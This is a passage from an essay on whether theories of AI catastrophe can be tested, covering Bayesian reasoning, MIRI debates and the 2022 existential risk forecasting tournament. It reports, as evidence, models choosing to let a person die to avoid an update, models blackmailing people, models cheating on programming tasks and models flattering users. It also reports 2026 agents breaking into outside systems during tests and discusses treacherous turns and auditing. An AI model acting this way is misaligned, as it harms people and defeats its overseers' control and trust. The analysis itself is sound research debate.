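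Yudkowsky's own words give some support to the accusation that the theory was adjusted afterwards. When he told Ngo in 2021 that he had missed the duller route to powerful AI, he also said that his old arguments about self-improvement were still true of their subject, which he considered very different from having made a wrong argument. Ngo answered that the old forecast had rested on an unstated assumption that nothing else would matter first, and that this made the whole argument incorrect. Yudkowsky said "Sure", and added that people should learn to state such assumptions. He also said that he had only ever presented self-improvement as a way for AI to go far beyond human level, not as the way it would reach that level. A reader would need his writings from before the surprise to check this last claim.

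### The price of saying that anything could happen

Suppose ten facts about current AI systems come to light, and each could have gone one of two ways. A confident theory gave a 90% chance to each result that occurred. A noncommittal theory gave each one 50%, because it allows almost anything to happen before the end. Each result favours the confident theory by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so ten independent results favour it by

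1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357

to 1. Nothing has contradicted the noncommittal theory. But someone who started out thinking it 20 times as likely as its rival should now think the rival about 18 times as likely.

The confident theory can gain this much only because wrong predictions would count heavily against it. If three of the ten results go against it, the ratio is 1.8⁷ × 0.2³, or about 0.49, and the evidence favors the noncommittal theory by about 2 to 1.

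The results also have to be independent, and observations of AI often aren't. Suppose the ten facts are that ten chatbots from different companies, all trained in much the same way, turned out polite. A person with the noncommittal theory might give the first one a 50% chance of being polite. After seeing it, they would sensibly give the next one about 90%, since the same method will probably have the same effect. From then on both theories give the same probability, so all ten chatbots together favour the confident theory by only 1.8 to 1. The figure of 357 applies only if the person keeps giving each new chatbot a 50% chance, however many polite ones they have already seen.

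If both theories give a 90% probability that a chatbot will behave well, the likelihood ratio is 1 each time one does, and observing ten thousand polite chatbots would not help us tell which theory is right. This is the best defence open to someone with the alarmed intuition, but it works only if they expected weak systems to behave well. Someone who said that anything could happen gave good behaviour a lower probability, and has to accept that the evidence favours the other theory.

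Good results can also be evidence against one alarming theory but not another. Ten polite chatbots are evidence against the theory that AI is hard to align at every level of ability. They don't help anyone choose between two theories on which weak systems are easy to align, one in which powerful systems are easy to align too and one in which powerful systems will kill us.

### Predicting the end without the middle

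Barnett had made much the same complaint 18 months before the essay, in the LessWrong discussion under *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. MIRI (2024) published the strategy on 29 May 2024 to accompany its shift from technical alignment research towards policy. Barnett put the chance of doom this century below 20%, and understood several people at MIRI to put it above 80% unless the world paused AI development. He thought a model good enough to justify so much confidence should also produce new predictions about the years before doom. According to Barnett, Yudkowsky answered that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. Barnett called this a cop-out, because forecasts usually get worse further into the future.

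Other readers gave examples of endpoints that are easier to predict than paths. Scientists can say something about the climate in 2100 but not about the weather in two months. Anyone can predict that Stockfish, a chess program, will beat them, even though they can't predict its moves. One reader called this the classic MIRI example. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute could decay at any moment, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, which is less than one in a billion billion.

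These examples show that Yudkowsky's answer is possible, but also that such confidence normally requires a record of many similar cases. We can be sure about the atom because physicists have watched huge numbers of similar atoms, half of which decayed within the first minute, and about Stockfish because it has won a great many games. Another reader pointed out that people who forecast the climate of 2100 nearly always make forecasts for 2040 and 2070 too, and would look suspicious if they didn't. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next week, though perhaps not what colour it is. It seems fair to expect people who predict an AI catastrophe to predict the earlier events their theory is about, though not everything that happens on the way.

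Barnett also doubted that AI has an endpoint as clear as checkmate. He asked why anyone should picture a contest between all humans and all AIs that only one side can win. He also asked whether the AI would care about winning, and whether winning meant killing everyone or just ending up richer. Supporters of the chess comparison can answer these questions only by adding premises that Stockfish's record doesn't support.

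One commenter preferred to compare superintelligence with flight. Leonardo da Vinci saw that birds could fly and concluded that people could too, centuries before anyone built an aeroplane. Human brains likewise show that intelligence is possible, and it would be odd if they were the best that physics allows. Barnett accepted that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but he objected to the 80%. Showing that something is possible doesn't establish how likely it is to go wrong, just as Leonardo couldn't have worked out the accident rate of aeroplanes by watching birds.

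### How much the middle can teach

Barnett and colleagues think the years before superintelligence will be full of useful evidence. They expect AIs to spend some time able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, while developers notice problems and fix them. Microsoft is their example of something with this intermediate level of power, since nobody could easily switch it off but it couldn't take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a slow approach would help much, and compare it to raising hostile dragons, which will roast their keepers as adults whether they grow up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer.

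Yudkowsky and Soares take another example from evolution, which "trained" humans to pass on their genes. Prehistoric humans did this well, but their descendants invented birth control. For most of human history, a creature that wanted sex would have behaved much like one that wanted descendants, so an outside observer would have had little warning of birth control.

Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution is a poor guide to AI. Evolution could only adjust the genome, which contains nothing a person learns during life. Gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks, adjusts the whole network directly, so Barnett and colleagues think it is more like a child's upbringing. They argue that if everyone around a child thinks lending money at interest is immoral, the child will almost certainly grow up to agree. S.K. answers that societies have also tried, with less success,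 to teach people not to have sex outside marriage.

Even if the comparison with evolution is right, some things could have been learned early. An experimenter who had offered prehistoric humans sex without the possibility of children would have learned a lot about what they wanted. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend something similar for AI. They say that an AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with stranger aims will act alike in ordinary conditions, so people should look at how models behave in strange and stressful ones. Their theory can therefore be tested before a catastrophe. It should lose some support if a series of new models behaves well in every odd situation testers can devise and nobody can talk them out of their rules.

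But the supplement also says that lessons from today's models may not carry over to superintelligence. AIs might rewrite themselves or build their own successors, or researchers might discover a new method that makes current models irrelevant. All of this is possible, but if superintelligence will have so little in common with today's chatbots that their good behavior is weak evidence about it, then a chatbot blackmailing people is weak evidence too.

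The middle also matters to someone who is certain that current training methods will eventually fail, because it matters when they fail. Developers will have trustworthy AIs to help them with the next step if the methods keep working until AIs are as capable as human researchers, but not if the methods fail earlier. So each more capable model that behaves well should make this person a bit more hopeful, unless they think its good behaviour is an act.

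A danger could still exist without any early signs. A former MIRI researcher told Barnett that he expected someone to build a dangerous AI, but had little idea how or when the first company would manage it. He saw no reason why predicting doom should give a person practical insights into AI progress. That is reasonable, since a person can foresee a danger without understanding the industry that will produce it. It is harder to see how anyone could be more than 80% sure of the outcome without a theory that has implications for the systems already in use.

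### Compared with what?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, joined the discussion and later talked to Barnett in person. He came away thinking that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If a theory of doom and a theory of no doom predict the same things until it is too late, they are equally untestable. A critic who says "your theory is unfalsifiable, so I believe the opposite" must be relying on something else, such as a low starting probability or the opinion of people they trust.

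Martin Randall, another participant, thought that a claim could be falsifiable even if its opposite wasn't. For example, if Jesus came again tomorrow, that would refute the claim that he never will, but if he doesn't come tomorrow, neither that claim nor its opposite is refuted. Kokotajlo replied that believers must assign some small probability to his returning tomorrow, so each day without a return is slight evidence against their belief. Both are correct on their own terms, because Randall was using the ordinary definition of falsifiability, in which an observation has to contradict a theory, and Kokotajlo was talking about likelihood ratios.

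We can use Kokotajlo's version to calculate how slight the evidence is. Suppose someone has a 20% credence in a theory that gives catastrophe a 1% chance each year, and the rival theory gives it no chance. Under the first theory, ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of 0.99¹⁰, about 90%, so the person's credence in it falls only to about 18%. If the theory gave catastrophe a 20% chance each year, their credence would fall below 3%. Years without a catastrophe don't count against the claim in the book's title, because it is only about what will happen once somebody has built a superintelligence.

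Barnett's comment fits Kokotajlo's description. He said that the record of past technology gave him a low starting probability of doom, and that purely theoretical arguments hadn't persuaded him to raise it. That position is respectable, but it depends on the starting probability. If no observation can distinguish the two theories yet, someone who starts at 5% and someone who starts at 80% should both keep their estimates. Calling a theory untestable is a good reply to someone who claims that events have confirmed it, but it doesn't show that their original estimate was too high.

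The alignment researcher Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, made the point about confirmation in the same discussion. Turner said that people at MIRI seemed to have become more confident over the years. If observations had caused this, other observations would have made them less confident, so their theory had been making predictions all along. A reader objected that people can become more pessimistic just by thinking, as a mathematician can learn something new without observing anything. Another participant had grown more worried partly by watching other people's plans for alignment fail to hold up, and so predicted that researchers would continue to have no clear theory of alignment. Most sceptics would probably make the same prediction, since they expect developers to manage without such a theory.

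Sceptics' predictions about the near future aren't obviously more precise. Barnett and colleagues say that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as OpenAI found and patched problems, and they expect this to keep working. They don't say how quickly problems should become rarer, or how bad an incident would have to be to show that patching had failed. They can say that AI is safe if nothing goes wrong, and that developers are learning if something does. They could lose all 357 points to an alarmed person who had made definite predictions.

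Critics of MIRI may have adjusted their views too. One participant in the discussion complained that people used to say human-level AI wasn't coming and wouldn't kill everyone if it did. As evidence grew that it was coming, the participant said, they dropped the first claim and began calling the other side's prediction unfalsifiable. The complaint may be unfair to any particular critic, and Barnett himself expected very capable AI, but it is a good reason to check both sides' old statements.

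Randall extracted claims from a 2007 blog post, which he chose because it was MIRI's first. The claims were that an AI could make money, be charismatic and do interesting things over the internet without a robot body. He thought they had aged very well, considering how few people accepted them in 2007. But they were about what an AI *could* do, so charmless chatbots in 2025 would not have disproved the claim that an AI can be charismatic.

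### Ngo asks for a successful prediction

In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about whether expected utility theory deserved Yudkowsky's trust. Ngo asked whether the theory had made successful predictions, perhaps in economics. Yudkowsky said that the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because evolution had trained creatures to run around the savanna and they had gone to the moon. Ngo replied that he was asking specifically about predictions.

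Yudkowsky said that the theory rarely gets credit for those predictions, because people have already made shallower versions of them. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy sex. Listeners will object that everyone already knew this, he said, even though no other theory of the mind specifically predicts it. Similarly, expected utility theory predicts that people want some things more than others and act on what they think is likely. For example, if a regulation stops someone from making money one way, they will look for a way round it.

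Ngo thought this was too easy, since any theory can fit what people already know. He said that cleverer people than either of them had fallen for theories that fitted old data very well, and that making predictions that could fail is roughly the only reliable protection science has against this. He expected a deep theory to explain unexpected things, as probability theory did with the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many random quantities tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky said he could then claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success, but he thought this would be too easy.

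He also said that people have only two major examples of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that those who refuse to draw conclusions from them will end up using some other theory without admitting it. He would love a theory with detailed predictions confirmed by experiments, but he didn't have one. He compared the situation to being lost in a forest, where a person doesn't wait for a tested theory of forests but guesses which way is north and walks, with less confidence than if they had a map. Ngo answered that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky believed, so weaknesses in the theory that implied they were lost mattered a great deal.

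Bayes' rule supports Yudkowsky's position on timing. The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on whether the observation came before or after the theory, so old facts count in full if the theory really implies them. But it is hard to tell whether it does, because someone who already knows the answer can easily construct an argument for it, and will often believe that the argument came from the theory. If they have to state the answer before it is known, other people can see whether they were using the theory or just their memory. Ngo was therefore asking for a check on Yudkowsky's reasoning as much as on the theory.

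Yudkowsky's examples also have a problem that better timing wouldn't solve. People who expect AI to turn out well also expect humans to want things and to look for ways round regulations. The two sides disagree about whether training will give AIs goals that humans get in the way of, and the examples aren't evidence either way. Yudkowsky did offer one advance prediction about AI. He said that a large network trained until it can solve many new kinds of problem will tend to give weights to outcomes and divide its resources between competing plans accordingly. The agents of 2026, which plan and carry out long tasks, loosely fit this prediction, but anyone who thought AI agents would be useful would also have expected them.

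A reader later tried to supply the kind of prediction Ngo wanted, using bacteria. A cell that can turn substance A into B and back shouldn't run both reactions at once if the cycle wastes energy. Expected utility theory extends this to the cell's whole chemistry. It should be possible to assign every substance a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction that turns more value into less. If a cell seemed to break this rule, biologists should find that it was gaining something they hadn't noticed. If they found nothing, this would count heavily against the theory. The reader hadn't seen any data on this, so it was a proper advance prediction. Even if it succeeds, it will be better evidence about bacteria than about the goals of a trained network.

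Yudkowsky said that because his theory lacks confirmed predictions, he is less confident in it than he would be in thermodynamics, and he watches for what he calls a miracle. When Ngo asked how likely a miracle was to save humanity, he said less than 10%, largely because people seemed so unprepared to take advantage of one. That is much less certain than physics, but still very confident for someone without confirmed predictions.

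### Whether the misbehaviour looks alien

The book's supplement lists six kinds of bad behaviour from models released up to 2025. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people and tried to write self-spreading malware. In an invented scenario, nine out of ten models from several companies chose to let a person die to avoid an update, or at least acted this out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks. The other three are Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT flattering its users after an update, and chatbots encouraging people's delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say this behaviour is exactly what a theory of "alien drives" predicts, and that it contradicts the theory that "it's easy to make AIs nice".

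Barnett and colleagues say that every item on the list fits "human drives" better. They point out that Hitler was a human, and add that most chatbots, like most people, don't behave this way.

They are right that the list is poor evidence of anything alien, because people also blackmail, cheat and flatter each other, and models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives this as a reason to question the book's argument. Early in training, a model has to learn what people mean by words like "honesty" and "helpfulness", so it may come to represent those concepts much as humans do.

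But the supplement has stranger examples that the essay doesn't discuss. GPT-5 wrote awful prose that other models judged delightful. In Minecraft, a Claude model kept walling players into a small box to protect them. S.K. adds a version of ChatGPT that became obsessed with spirals and told its users to post about them on Reddit. A human could conceivably do any of these things, but the theory of human drives doesn't make them likely. S.K. also notes that Grok became MechaHitler after its company told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. No ordinary employee would have taken the instruction that way. Nobody was trying to trick Grok, which matters because Barnett and colleagues dismiss much of the strange behaviour as a response to deliberately misleading inputs.

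In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares offer an explanation for why so much of the behaviour looks human. They describe a language model as something that swaps between masks, and say the machinery that chooses the mask is what matters. A human-sounding villain could therefore come from something quite inhuman. This may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test. If strange behaviour shows the machinery and human behaviour shows only a mask, it is hard to say what behaviour would show that the machinery was human.

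Whether the cause of these behaviours is called human or alien also matters less than the argument about it suggests. Barnett and colleagues reason that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, then AIs with similar morals should be too. S.K. replies that in that case alignment might be no easier than stopping the Germans from supporting the Nazis. The question of catastrophe depends on whether developers can get the behaviour they want in situations they haven't tested. Under either label, all six behaviours are some evidence that they can't always do so.

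It is hard to say how strong that evidence is, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose the list after they had seen what the models did. With hundreds of millions of people using chatbots, anyone could compile six disturbing stories, or six touching ones. Some of the behaviour also came from scenarios that Anthropic had built to provoke it. The supplement says that Claude appears so often because the other companies hardly run such tests, so the list partly reflects which companies run tests. The rival theory is also easier to refute than the view of Barnett and colleagues, who never claim that models come out nice the first time but think that developers can fix them.

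We can't conclude much from the rarity of the behaviour either. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the supplement, warns against assuming that an AI is 95% nice because it acts nice 95% of the time. Its aims may just happen to produce nice behaviour in 95% of the situations it has met so far. To find out, people need to know whether the other 5% of cases are random slips or have something in common.

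### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Some were taking security tests at the time and weren't supposed to reach the outside world. These incidents are better evidence than a chatbot's claims about itself, because the agents acted on real systems and nobody had asked them to attack those targets.

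Several people can claim to have expected something like this. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, published *Why AI won’t do what we want by default* before the summer's incidents became public. He argued that training an AI to pursue long-term goals is likely to teach it self-preservation as a side effect, and he expected such agents to seek resources, lie and cheat. His forecast is the most specific of those considered here, though a break-in during a test fits cheating better than accumulating resources.

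Duncan Sabien, a writer associated with MIRI, says that current models are bearing out things MIRI has been saying for years about "emergent drives and deception and hacking and brittle proxies". A proxy here is a measurable stand-in for what developers want, such as a test score. Sabien may well be right, since people at MIRI were worrying about AIs that pursue the wrong target long before there were any agents to observe. But a phrase like "emergent drives" covers many possible events, and nobody can score it without a date or a probability. Yudkowsky's remark about regulations comes surprisingly close to a prediction, because an agent that wants a high score might treat a test's restrictions as one more rule to get round. However, he was talking about people and offered the remark as an example of something obvious.

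Barnett and colleagues didn't predict the break-ins, but their account allowed for them. In November 2025 they wrote that the most plausible future risks were ones that had already appeared in existing systems, including reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. An agent that breaks into a computer to improve its test score is reward hacking on a larger scale. They also expected a period in which AIs could sometimes resist control. The incidents are harder to reconcile with their claim that models had become dramatically more controllable.

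How far the break-ins should move someone depends on the probability each side would have given them beforehand. Suppose believers in the alarmed theory had given a 60% chance of at least one such incident by the end of 2026, and sceptics, who think developers will fix problems as they arise, had given 30%. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a person with a 20% credence in the alarmed theory should raise it to 33%. If the sceptics had also said 60%, the incidents would not favour either theory. These numbers are invented. Neither the book's supplement nor the Mechanize essay gives a probability for such incidents, so each side can now say it would have given a high one.

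The break-ins support the claim that training can produce agents that ignore the limits their developers set, but they count slightly against the strictest version of the treacherous turn, because these agents gave very clear signs of trouble and developers caught them. That is mildly reassuring for people who feared there would be no warning. It would be more reassuring if the agents had been able to hide what they were doing and hadn't, but they may not have been thinking that far ahead.

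The two sides could still predict what happens next. If Barnett and colleagues are right, developers will learn from the incidents, and later agents should break into outside systems less often for the same amount of work, even as they become more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory seems to imply that fixes will stop the kinds of break-in developers have already seen, while new kinds appear in unfamiliar conditions. An outside auditor could count both kinds each year until 2030. A believer in the strict treacherous turn might expect both counts to fall, because more capable agents would detect when they were being audited, but would have to say so before the first figures came out.

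## What forecasting records show so far

Suppose an auditor counts the break-ins, and by 2030 one side has predicted them much better than the other. That side will have shown that it understands how AI systems behave in the near term, but it isn't obvious that anyone should trust it more about 2100. Someone who reads the research closely can predict next year's models well and still have no special insight into whether powerful systems will turn on people. But if we can only learn who was right from the catastrophe itself, nobody can earn trust in time for it to be useful.

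In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find near-term events that can stand in for the long-run outcome. Karger and Tetlock nevertheless helped run a tournament on the subject in the summer of 2022, and some of its questions now have answers.

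### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, and the others worked on nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or long-run risks in general. Karger describes the process in *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Participants first made forecasts in private, then revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and finally each team looked at what the other teams had said. The participants wrote more than five million words.

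"Extinction" in this tournament meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, and a "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years. These were some of the final forecasts for the period up to 2100:

| Event before 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Asteroids or other natural events cause extinction | 0.004% | about the same |
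| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in a year | 25% | 2–3% |

The experts don't seem to have been gloomier about everything, a possibility Karger had considered beforehand. In the row on natural events, both groups gave nearly the same tiny estimate, and people know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth. The groups also mostly agreed that AI would become very capable. The experts' typical date for an advanced AI system was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060, and they were 12 years apart on when an AI would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers. They disagreed much more about what such systems would do to the world.

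Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were just wrong. He also suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they would rather work on reducing the risks than spend 50 hours estimating them. So the tournament may have missed the most confident people on both sides.

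### Paying for forecasts about 2100

For questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, the organisers set aside money for accuracy bonuses. Bonuses don't work for questions about 2100, since few people will think harder today for the chance of $10 in 78 years. For these, the organisers used a method from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) that pays people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Participants gave their own view of each existential risk with no payment attached, then tried to guess the answers of the superforecasters and of the experts.

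Karger and his co-authors had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon have answers. A third of them gave their opinions without pay, another third could earn money for accurate forecasts, and the rest could earn money for matching a group of superforecasters. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid one.

Paying people to match superforecasters' answers worked on short-range questions because superforecasters are good at those, so participants had a reason to look for the right answer. Karger points out that if you had to predict what a random New Yorker thinks about something complicated, you might just say 50%. Nobody has shown that superforecasters or experts are good at estimating the chance of extinction, so paying people to match them on that question may mostly reward knowing the group's opinion.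 The organisers seem to have seen this problem, because they based their main results on the unpaid answers.

### Four months of argument

The organisers also gave cash prizes to people whose teammates found their comments and explanations most useful. Even so, the two groups hardly persuaded each other. In their first, private forecasts, the AI experts gave extinction from AI a 6% chance and the superforecasters gave it 0.5%. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points had halved, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with 12 times at the start. The superforecasters had also moved slightly away from the experts. Karger doesn't see the experts' change as strong evidence of persuasion, because the news may have caused it.

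Some of the arguments were unproductive. Karger describes experts who said they had based their forecasts on *The Precipice*, a book in which the philosopher Toby Ord gives his own estimates of existential risks. A superforecaster would reply that this was one random philosopher's opinion, not evidence. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. He didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, but he had met only a small fraction of the participants and may have missed those who had it. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few key disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would become superhuman, but the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions.

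When the Institute tried again in 2023 with fewer people, more time and regular video calls, the two sides ended up almost as far apart as they had started. The better format might have helped, but only a little. Forecasters also got new evidence when ChatGPT came out a month after the tournament closed and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. The Institute went back to a few of them that May, and most kept their old estimates.

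Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the stalemate would be puzzling if participants had carefully weighed clues about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. They found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people would be about the long run.

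Both findings fit the explanation, but the first also fits the theory that AI will look harmless until it is powerful. An honest, careful person who holds that theory should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The theory doesn't explain why these participants overestimated how worried superforecasters were. That mistake suggests that they spent much of their time among people who agreed with them.

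### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four measures of that progress. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and QuALITY a test of reading long passages. The last column is the experts' figure divided by the superforecasters'.

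| Measure | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The ratios are likelihood ratios in favour of the experts as forecasters of AI progress. Multiplying the four would give about 65 to 1, but the results aren't independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and this affected all of them. The evidence for the experts may therefore be only a little stronger than the best single result, 3.7 to 1.

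The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters had typically predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000. In all these cases the experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI and climate experts were different people, so the climate results don't show that the AI experts were merely lucky. But they are a reason not to treat the AI results as proof that experts in general forecast better.

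Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at about the third percentile.

Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than the trend rule.

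The success of the no-change rule gives some support to sceptics who think the world changes slowly, at least for periods of two or three years. But the Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A person who gives every disaster a probability of zero will get excellent scores on such questions until the first disaster. Trends give the sceptics no more support, because extending the trend in AI capabilities far enough leads to very powerful systems.

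### What a correlation near zero can show

The Institute also checked whether the people who did best on the 38 questions had given higher or lower estimates of the various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so this evidence doesn't show that the best forecasters are either more or less worried about AI than the others.

It would be a mistake to conclude that skill at near-term forecasting has nothing to do with skill at forecasting catastrophes. One reason is that 38 questions measure skill badly. Scores depend partly on luck, and luck hides real relationships. If everything else is measured well, the correlation we can expect to see is roughly

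observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here means the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from lasting skill. If, to use invented numbers, reliability is only 25% and the true correlation between skill and worry is 0.3, the observed correlation will be about 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. With 169 people, chance alone can produce a correlation that large in either direction, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. It would probably have detected a strong one, because a true correlation of 0.8 would still show up as 0.4.

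The questions also had a problem that adding more of the same kind wouldn't fix. Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found hardly any short-run questions on which their typical forecasts differed much. The low correlation was therefore likely as soon as people submitted their forecasts, before anyone knew the answers. It mainly shows that these questions couldn't separate the two groups, much as the short-term cruxes couldn't in the Institute's later project.

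The AI experts were more worried than the superforecasters, and their forecasts were closer on all four measures of AI progress. This counts slightly in favour of the worried side. But the two groups also differed in what they read, whom they knew and why they had signed up. With only two groups to compare, we can't tell whether the experts forecast better because of the same understanding that made them worry or just because they followed the field.

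Some questions that resolve in 2030 should be more informative because the groups disagreed about them. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, to which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, and the superforecasters by 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09 to 1, if he doesn't. Either way, the result will be about capabilities, and an AGI that Bostrom recognises could still be harmless.

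### Newer forecasts, including one that was too fast

After publishing these results, the Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP, a panel of experts who make repeated forecasts about AI over several years. In 2026 the Institute said that, judging by recent benchmark results, the panel's median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. If so, the mistake of 2022 has continued despite ChatGPT and later developments. Repeating the survey shows whether people correct their expectations after each surprise or just predict the same slow progress starting a year later.

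Alarmed forecasters have made the opposite mistake of expecting progress too soon. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, later graded that scenario. They concluded that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace it described, then revised the figure to about 75%. If the pace stays constant, a development that the scenario places two years after its start will take about 37 months at 65%, or 32 months at 75%.

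Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions. They chose which measures to include and how to combine them into one percentage, and a critic might have chosen differently. But they reported that they had predicted faster progress than occurred, which they would have been unlikely to do if they wanted to flatter themselves. They had also written down enough detail for anyone to attempt a grade, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that 2027 would look pretty much like 2025 is much harder to grade as 65% or 75% right. Even a perfect grade for the scenario's early years would be weak evidence for its ending, because the early years are mostly about what AI can do, and the ending depends on AI's goals and whether anyone can stop it.

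### Forecasts that people remember making

Karger and Tetlock got the idea for their tournament partly from Covid. After the pandemic began, they noticed people claiming to have predicted that something like it would be a catastrophe, but they couldn't find any earlier systematic survey showing who had. Some of these people were probably telling the truth, but people repeat the warnings that came true and forget the rest, usually without meaning to deceive anyone.

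Suppose someone makes 20 vague predictions over a decade, each with a 30% chance of seeming to come true. On average, six will. If the person later lists only those six, they will seem to have foresight, and readers would need to see the other 14 to tell that the record is unremarkable. Vaguer wording makes this worse by raising the chance that some event will seem to fit each prediction.

In 2022 a LessWrong post, *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, criticized Yudkowsky for scorning forecasters who were slow to change their minds about AI when he had no comparable public record of scored forecasts himself. A person may have good judgment without joining a forecasting site, and Yudkowsky had published his views for years and made a few public bets. He later earned his one bit from the Olympiad bet and admitted a large miss to Ngo, which is better than no record.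 But the criticism holds even if he was right about AI, because nobody can work out a success rate from his old essays without a complete list of what he predicted and how sure he was.

Sceptics also choose their examples. They often cite Hinton's advice about radiologists, a specific claim about AI that proved badly wrong. Alarmed people can respond that superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold, which it later did. Both examples are real, but people tend to pick the one that supports the view they already hold.

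Early results can also mislead careful writers. In 2023, Alexander looked for signs of who was winning the tournament. A leak had suggested that GPT-4 cost $63 million to train, while the superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million. GPT-4 also seemed close to passing a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. The experts had expected a machine to pass in 2045 and the superforecasters in 2060. Alexander wrote that the experts looked better, and later results on AI progress supported him. But across all the questions that had resolved by 2025, the two groups did equally well.

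In September 2024, before he had the full results, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris's listeners what he expected. He thought the results would be "muddled", that experts might do better on AI, and that there would be no clear relationship between accuracy and worry. All of this turned out to be right. He gave no probabilities and had already seen hints from a few questions, so the predictions weren't especially impressive. But they could have been wrong, and anyone can look them up.

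### Forecasting capabilities and forecasting harm

The superforecasters predicted AI benchmark results poorly, but their low estimate of the risk rested mostly on what they expected to happen once AGI existed, which benchmarks don't test. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked them to suppose that people would build AGI by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%. So even if they had greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress and fully corrected for it, their estimate would still have been about a third of the experts' 3%.

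People who forecast capabilities well have usually learned how fast models improve with more computing power and data, and they have had hundreds of benchmark results to learn from. To forecast harm, they also need to know what goals training produces, how companies and governments respond to warnings, and how hard it is to kill or disempower billions of people. The break-ins of 2026 may teach them something about how agents behave, but a computer intrusion is very far from extinction.

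Extinction forecasts also involve very small probabilities, and Karger says there is hardly any research on whether people can estimate these well. Most of what we know about good forecasting comes from questions where the right probability was between 20% and 80%.

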